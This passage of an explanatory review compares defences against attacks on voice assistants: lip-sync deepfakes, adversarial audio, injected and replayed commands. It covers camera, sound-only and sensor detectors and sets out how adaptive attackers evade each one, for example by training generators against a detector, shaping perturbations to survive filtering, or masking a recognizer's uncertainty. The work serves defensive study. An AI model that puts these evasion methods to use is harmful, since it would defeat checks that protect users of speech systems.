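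Prajwal and colleagues guided the training with their own version of SyncNet, trained on different data, and used the public SyncNet only to produce these scores. Training against one synchrony network therefore also worked against another, whereas the small perturbations failed to transfer between versions of TalkNet. This is probably because the redrawn lips move with the new sound, which any good synchrony network should detect. Keeping the detector private therefore offers much less protection against redrawn lips than against small perturbations.

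### Redrawn lips and adversarial audio

Retalking works best when the attacker also replaces the speech. The case is different if the sound contains the original words with a small perturbation, and only the recognizer's text is false. The lips can then fit the sound or the false text, but not both:

| Sound | Lips | Synchrony check | Transcript check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words with a perturbation | Original | Match, apart from any effect of the noise | Mismatch |
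| Original words with a perturbation | Redrawn to fit the false text | Mismatch | Match |
| New speech | Redrawn to fit the new speech | Match | Match |

A service that ran both checks could therefore make retalking much less useful for adversarial audio, as long as the original and false words looked different on the lips. The attacker would still have to fool one of the networks with a pixel perturbation, or give up on adversarial audio and replace the speech, for example with a cloned voice. In that case, listeners would hear the false words too.

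Generators can also learn from lip-reading networks. TalkLip uses one to train its generator to produce lip movements that a program can read as the intended words. This helps a fake pass transcript checks, just as Wav2Lip's training helps one pass synchrony checks. The dataset from *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* includes fakes made with TalkLip.

### How well a detector catches redrawn mouths

C-MIND, the detector by Zong and colleagues that compares lips and sound frame by frame, still caught most retalked videos from a program it had seen in training. People did much worse. The table shows the share of fakes that each flagged:

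| Retalked videos | C-MIND | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip, another person's speech | 95.0% | 37.2% |
| Wav2Lip, same person's speech | 93.4% | 35.0% |
| Video-Retalking, not used in training | 82.8% | – |

The ten people in this test had flagged about 87 percent of videos in which only the soundtrack was fake. Redrawing the mouth thus removed most of the evidence they had been using. A human moderator watching a suspicious clip would be a poor safeguard against this attack.

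C-MIND missed about 6 percent of the Wav2Lip videos and 17 percent of those from Video-Retalking. It caught 519 of the 627 Video-Retalking videos, so its true detection rate on similar fakes is plausibly between 80 and 86 percent. After training on FakeAVCeleb, C-MIND correctly classified 278 of 280 test clips, which showed new speakers but came from the same collection as the training data.

The drop suggests that C-MIND partly learned patterns specific to Wav2Lip videos instead of a general rule about speech. The version that averaged each stream over the whole clip caught most Wav2Lip videos but not replaced soundtracks, which supports this interpretation. Newer programs may leave fewer visual flaws for a detector to learn.

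SyncNet flagged 80 percent of the Video-Retalking clips in the same study, but this means little because it also rejected most of the genuine videos.

An attacker who can test videos in private can generate several and use one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 17 percent chance of passing, at least one of four attempts will pass about 53 percent of the time, and at least one of ten about 85 percent. Attempts with the same speaker and sentence are probably not independent, so the real figures could be lower. The attacker could also train a new generator with C-MIND's output as an extra loss, as Prajwal and colleagues did with SyncNet. Zong and colleagues did not test this, so the 82.8 percent result is for an attacker who wasn't trying to fool their detector.

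### Comparing the lips with the head

*Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* proposes detecting altered videos by checking whether the head and lip movements match, which most generators don't optimize. When people talk, their heads move slightly with the rhythm and emphasis of their speech. Wav2Lip keeps the head movements from the original video, which accompanied different words. Other programs generate the head and lip movements separately. In both cases, the head and lip movements can each look plausible but not fit together.

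The detector, LipDA, analyses five frames at a time. One encoder converts images of the lips into a vector l, and another converts the positions of 468 points on the face into a vector p. The training loss is similar to SyncNet's, but it compares the lips with the head instead of the sound. A genuine video adds ‖p − l‖² to the loss, which pulls the vectors together. A fake adds max(0, γ − ‖p − l‖²), which pushes them apart until their squared distance reaches the margin γ. A small classifier combines the two vectors and classifies the clip as genuine or fake.

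In one test, accuracy fell from 97.9 to 74.8 percent without the head information and to 53.5 percent without the lip information, so the detector relies on both. The 468 points used for the head information cover the whole face, including the mouth, so the test doesn't fully separate lip movement from head movement.

The full version adds a score for how well the lips match the sound. On videos from three generators that it had not seen in training, it was more accurate than SpeechForensics, the best of the other detectors in the test:

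| Generator | LipDA | SpeechForensics |
|---|---|---|
| Sonic | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| KDTalker | 84.6% | 83.9% |
| OmniSync | 95.5% | 90.0% |

The researchers made the Sonic and KDTalker fakes by animating still photographs with clean studio speech, but took the genuine videos from another collection. Differences between the collections could have helped the detectors tell fake videos from genuine ones. These two results also may not apply to an attacker who edits the lips in a real video to match different audio, because the edited video keeps its natural head movements.

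Accuracy combines missed fakes and false alarms, and the available false alarm figure is hard to interpret. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* reports that, on face swaps from the Celeb-DF collection, LipDA wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of genuine videos and missed 1.5 percent of fakes. Those rates imply an accuracy of at least 95.7 percent, but the reported accuracy is 92.8 percent, so the figures can't all describe the same threshold.

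*Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* argues that an attacker can easily optimize the match between lips and sound, but would find it much harder to reproduce how the head moves with speech. A sound usually calls for a particular mouth shape, whereas many head movements can go with the same sentence. This is a reasonable explanation of why current generators fail, but a weaker prediction about an adaptive attacker, who could add LipDA's score to the generator's training. The attacker could also choose a source video in which the speaker keeps their head fairly still, such as someone reading a statement, because LipDA is less reliable on such clips.

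Comparing lip and head movements also can't replace a synchrony check. If an attacker injects a voice command and leaves the video alone, the lips and head both belong to the real person and move together naturally, so a detector that compared only those movements would pass the command.

### Which attackers can change the video?

All these methods require control of the pixels. Someone who attacks a voice assistant with a loudspeaker, an ultrasonic transmitter or a laser can neither perturb the video nor redraw the user's mouth. Altering the sound alone can still mislead the underlying model. *SoundBreak* reports that audio-only attacks on models that combine sound, video and text remained effective in simulated room acoustics.

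An attacker who can change only the audio can still adapt to a synchrony check. They would set εᵥ to zero in the joint objective and search for noise that changes the transcript while disturbing the synchrony score as little as possible. The original speech already matches the lips, so they only have to preserve that match. Injected speech is harder to adapt because no ordinary spoken command will match closed lips. The attacker could wait until the user is talking and choose a command with similar timing, but they would have little control over the result.

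The same attacker has even fewer options against a transcript check, because the sound can't influence a separate lip reader. They could use a false sentence that looks like the real one on the lips, or hope for a lip-reading error.

Altering what a live camera records is much harder than editing a file. A perturbation of three brightness levels would have to survive changing light, sensor noise and video compression. The attacker would also have to compute it before knowing exactly how the speaker would move. The attacker could avoid this calculation by holding a screen showing a retalked video in front of the lens, but that requires physical access and would be obvious to anyone in the room.

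Online meetings fall between a live scene and an uploaded file because participants control only their own cameras. They can use software to send a generated video instead, if the software can keep up with the conversation. To replace another participant's video, they would have to break into that person's device. An intruder with that much control could often switch off the check or enter the command directly.

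## Would sound alone or another sensor work better than a camera?

Sound-only detectors have better published results against adversarial audio than the synchrony check by Ma and colleagues. They also work in the dark and when the speaker is out of view. However, they rely on side effects of the perturbation, such as an unstable transcript, which ordinary speech from a hidden loudspeaker does not have. A camera is most useful against injected speech, although a phone or headset can also track the mouth without one.

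### Comparing half a recording with the whole

A recognizer should transcribe the first half of a genuine recording in much the same way with or without the rest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, based a detector on this regularity. It works in four steps:

1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Transcribe the first half on its own.
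3. Take the same number of words from the start of the whole transcript.
4. Calculate the word error rate between the two texts, and flag the recording if it is above a threshold.

In one example without an attack, the full recording was transcribed as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps". One word in six differs, so the score is 0.17. After an attack, the full recording was transcribed as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half as "he goes cancer". None of its three words matches "hey google please", so the score is 1. The attacker had computed the perturbation for the complete recording, and the first half alone did not produce the start of the false sentence.

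The detector's AUC was 0.94 and 0.93 on two collections of English speech. Yang and colleagues also tried to evade the detector themselves, and judged it resistant as long as it cut the recording at a random point. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion. Its attack designed each perturbation to work with cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording. Every attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector, even with random cuts. Evading the detector raised the median size of the largest change to any sample only from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale.

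### Making a harmless change to the sound

Small changes to a genuine recording rarely alter its transcript, but they can easily disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe each recording before and after such a change and flag it if the two texts differ too much:

d(f(x), f(g(x))) > τ

Here x is the recording, g the change, f the recognizer, d the character error rate between the transcripts, and τ the threshold. In one test, an attack made the recognizer output "browse to evil dot com". After the change, the recognizer output "i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about", which is the original sentence with one letter missing.

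Hussain and colleagues tested five changes to the audio, including filtering it, rounding the samples more coarsely and reducing the sampling rate. Against four existing attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. When the attacker optimized the perturbation to survive the change, the AUC for those three methods fell to between 0.11 and 0.45. An AUC below 0.5 means the transcripts of attacked recordings usually changed less than those of genuine ones. The perturbations were still 33 to 44 decibels quieter than the speech.

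A more drastic change worked better. It keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands over time, discarding the exact timing of the sound waves, and rebuilds a recording from that. The AUC was 0.97 against adaptive perturbations 29 decibels quieter than the speech, although only 34 percent of those attacks made the recognizer output the exact target. The defence failed, with an AUC of 0.48, when the perturbation was only 15 decibels quieter than the speech, loud enough that people would hear it clearly.

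### Reading the recognizer's uncertainty

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, found that the probabilities a recognizer gives to its possible outputs at each step are often less decisive under attack. One measure of this is the entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

H is 0.11 if three options have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.09 if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. DistriBlock averages a measure like H over all the steps, fits a bell curve to the averages from genuine recordings, and flags any recording whose average would be very unlikely under that curve. It doesn't need examples of attacks for training and adds about 0.02 seconds per recording on a powerful graphics processor.

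In tests of DistriBlock with seven recognizers in four languages, the average AUC was 0.99 against clean genuine speech and 0.97 against noisy genuine speech. With the threshold set for at most 1 percent false alarms where possible, the simplest version classified 91.6 percent of recordings correctly. Half the recordings were attacks, so this implies a detection rate of about 84 percent. The bell-curve estimate of SyncNet's detection rate against iterative attacks was 10 to 30 percent. The perturbations in the DistriBlock tests averaged 31 to 54 decibels quieter than the speech, probably at least as quiet as any that Ma and colleagues used.

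It was much worse at detecting some untargeted attacks. For one that changed relatively few words, the AUC was only 0.60.

An attacker who knew about DistriBlock could make the recognizer's uncertainty look normal, which reduced the accuracy of DistriBlock's versions to between 45 and 61 percent, where guessing would give 50. The attack also made the noise louder, only 5 to 18 decibels below the speech, so Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer added a second test that compares the transcripts before and after noise removal. This raised accuracy to between 88 and 97 percent, but the attacker had not prepared for the second test. Hussain and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can plan for simple filtering.

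### Results on current recognizers

Pizarro and colleagues (2026) compared several sound-only detectors on the same attacks. On three versions of Whisper, DistriBlock had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99, and temporal dependency had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.96. The researchers had to exclude utterances of one or two words because temporal dependency could not handle them. This seriously limits the method for commands such as "stop" or "unlock".

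The PVP detector runs the recognizer at three levels of numerical precision and averages the word error rates between each pair of transcripts. If two transcripts agree and the third differs from both in every word, the score is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. PVP had AUCs of only 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper, but it needs just the transcripts, whereas DistriBlock needs the recognizer's internal probabilities.

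They then combined the two methods and attacked every version using knowledge of how it worked. The table shows their results for three German recognizers. Ordinary attacks had a speech-to-noise ratio of 19 to 20 decibels, where a lower ratio means louder noise.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, adaptive attack | Speech-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 0.86–0.94 | 0.47–0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
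| DistriBlock | 0.95–0.96 | 0.68–0.70 | 15 dB |
| PVP score plus uncertainty | 0.98–0.99 | 0.63–0.64 | 8 to 10 dB |
| Uncertainty at all three precisions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.47–0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

The combined detectors did not stop any of the adaptive attacks from producing the attacker's sentence, but they forced the attacker to use much louder noise, in one case slightly stronger than the speech itself. The louder noise protects users only if someone is there to hear it.

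Newer attacks avoid adding noise directly to the waveform. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) searches for perturbations within the compressed representation used by an audio codec, so compressing the recording preserves them. A detector like WaveGuard therefore can't rely on compression as its harmless change to the recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that its attack, which alters speech features and then rebuilds the sound, remained effective against a defence based on voting across numerical precisions. That defence tries to correct the transcript rather than flag the attack, so the result is only indirect evidence against PVP as a detector.

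Detectors for models that act on speech directly have similar problems. Chen and colleagues, who disguised their perturbations as reverberation, tested a detector that examines which parts of the input a model weights most heavily. When they deliberately weakened the traces it looks for, the detector caught only 69 percent of attacks, while their measure of the attack's success fell by at most 0.10.

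Pizarro and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of defence to their combination. A transcript check would be a natural candidate, because the sound can't affect a separate lip reader. But each added check would bring more false alarms. If two checks each independently flag 1 percent of genuine commands by mistake, a system that reacts to either will flag about 2 percent.

### Speech that sounds genuine

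The same methods should be nearly useless against a clear injected command. The command is real speech from the wrong source, and the recognizer transcribes it correctly. Its output should therefore show little uncertainty, and the transcript should survive a cut or a small change to the sound.

A detector of AI-generated speech can help if the attacker uses a cloned voice. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) describes one that uses sound alone and reports accuracies of 82.9 to 99.9 percent across test collections, with the lowest on recordings in which only part of the speech was fake. The false alarm rate was at most 0.42 percent on studio speech, but 1.2 to 5.5 percent on genuine speech that was resynthesized, processed by online platforms, or in Polish. This kind of detector does not help if the attacker plays a recording of a real person, because the recording contains no generated speech.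 Checking the lips can help in that case, since the replaced soundtracks that C-MIND detected this way were all real speech.

Detecting the loudspeaker from its sound is also difficult. *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough* (Zhang, Tan and Yang) cites a 2017 competition in which systems for detecting replayed speech had an average equal error rate of about 25 percent. Ultrasonic commands may be easier to recognize. Ning and colleagues describe EarArray, a defence that uses differences in the signal's arrival time at several microphones.

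### Tracking the mouth without a camera

VoiceGesture, the system by Zhang, Tan and Yang, turns a phone into a motion sensor. While the user speaks, the phone's loudspeaker emits a 20-kilohertz tone, which people can't hear, and the microphone records its reflections from the lips, jaw and tongue. A part of the mouth that moves toward the microphone raises the frequency of the reflected tone, and one that moves away lowers it. The shift is roughly

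Δf = 2 · f₀ · v · cos α / c

where f₀ is the frequency of the tone, v the speed of the movement, α its angle to the microphone and c the speed of sound. Lips moving straight toward the phone at 10 centimetres a second would shift the tone by about 12 hertz. A mouth produces many different shifts at once because its parts move in different directions. A loudspeaker's diaphragm only moves back and forth, so it produces a simpler pattern.

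VoiceGesture compares the pattern with one the user recorded earlier while saying the same passphrase. With 21 participants, it detected live users with over 99 percent accuracy and an equal error rate of around 1 percent. The paper also considers attackers who silently mouth the passphrase while a distant loudspeaker plays the victim's voice.

In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) instead attached three motion sensors to the straps of a helmet, under the chin and on both sides of the jaw. They tested 43 native and non-native English speakers sitting, walking and using stairs. The median equal error rate was 0.01 or lower in every condition. The system doesn't need a passphrase because it learns how a person's jaw moves in free speech. Ineza and colleagues propose it for people who already wear headgear, such as soldiers and air traffic controllers. If the movement looks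 wrong, the listener gets a warning but the call continues, which limits the harm from false alarms.

Both systems confirm that a particular person is speaking, which only partly helps to check a command. If a hidden loudspeaker plays a command while the wearer is silent, the jaw sensors record no speech movement and the system can reject it. If the wearer is talking to someone at the time, the movement is genuine and would pass. Adversarial audio would also pass, because the right person is speaking.

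A command check would have to compare the movement with the sound or the recognized words. A developer could train one network on reflected tones or jaw motion and another on speech, as Chung and Zisserman did with lip images. VoiceGesture's stored passphrase would help little here, since users can phrase commands in many ways. Jaw sensors would record less detail about the lips than a camera does.

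### How the methods compare

The studies below used different recordings, attacks and measures, so their figures don't form a ranking. For example, an equal error rate for confirming a speaker's identity can't be compared with an AUC for detecting adversarial audio.

| Method | Attack covered | Equipment | Published performance | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyncNet confidence (Ma and colleagues) | Adversarial audio with altered video | Camera, microphone | AUC 0.74–0.99 | No |
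| C-MIND (Zong and colleagues) | Replaced speech | Camera, microphone | About 93% caught for new speakers, 0.9% false alarms | No |
| Transcript check | Adversarial audio, injected speech | Camera, microphone, lip reader | Tested only on deepfakes | No |
| Temporal dependency (Yang and colleagues) | Adversarial audio | Microphone | AUC 0.93–0.94 | Yes, it always succeeded |
| Rebuilding from 80 bands (Hussain and colleagues) | Adversarial audio | Microphone | AUC 0.97–1.00 | Yes, it needed loud noise |
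| DistriBlock | Adversarial audio | Microphone, recognizer's probabilities | About 84% caught at 1% false alarms | Yes, it succeeded with louder noise |
| VoiceGesture (Zhang and colleagues) | Replayed passphrase | Phone's loudspeaker and microphone | About 1% equal error rate | Yes, mimicry |
| Jaw sensors (Ineza and colleagues) | Cloned voice | Helmet with motion sensors | Median equal error rate of 1% or lower | Yes, motion estimated from video |

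### A filter over the microphone

A physical cover can also stop some attacks before they reach the recording. METAGUARDIAN, by Ning and colleagues, is a 3D-printed resin cover with small cavities that absorb sound between 16 and 40 kilohertz. The depth of a cavity plus the radius of its neck must be about a quarter of the wavelength it absorbs, which is 5.4 millimetres at 16 kilohertz and 2.1 millimetres at 40. Other passages amplify sound between 2 and 4 kilohertz, which distorts adversarial perturbations but leaves ordinary commands recognizable. The resin is opaque, so it also blocks lasers.

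Ning and colleagues tested the cover on nine devices. It stopped every tested case of five adversarial and three ultrasonic attacks, within the distances at which earlier studies had found them to work. It needs no power, software or view of the user. However, it has to let ordinary speech through, so it can't stop an audible command from a hidden loudspeaker. It would also weaken the 20-kilohertz reflections that VoiceGesture needs, so the two would be hard to use on the same microphone.

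### The costs of a camera

The most obvious drawback of a camera is the loss of privacy. A program can analyse the video on the device, keep only the mouth region and delete it after each command, but the camera still has to film the room to find a face. Replacing the camera with motion sensors doesn't fully solve the problem. Ineza and colleagues describe Face-Mic, a study that used the motion sensors in virtual reality headsets to identify speakers and showed promise for reconstructing what they said, all without a microphone.

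Video also requires more processing than sound. At SyncNet's input size, one second of grayscale mouth images takes up about 308,000 bytes (25 × 111 × 111), compared with 32,000 bytes for a second of 16-bit sound. A device could save power by starting the camera only when it detects its wake word, such as "Hey Google". The camera would miss the lip movements for the wake word, but the device could still check the command that follows.

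Any check can delay the response. A lip check can run alongside the recognizer, but it can't judge the whole command until the command ends. Sound-only detectors vary widely in speed. PVP took 0.08 seconds per recording on a powerful graphics processor, while a method that keeps adding random noise until the transcript changes took 7.4 seconds.

Users are often out of a camera's view, and a smart speaker may not have a camera. Sound-only detectors still work when someone calls out from the next room. VoiceGesture would not be a good replacement for a camera in that situation, because its tests used phones held at the ear or in front of the mouth, and the reflections it relies on weaken with distance. Radar can detect throat vibrations, but Ning and colleagues consider such equipment too bulky for portable devices and say it uses too much power.

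Owners usually can't add a software check themselves. Ning and colleagues list smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei that don't let outside software access the recorded audio. For these products, the manufacturer would have to build in a lip check or a sound-only detector.
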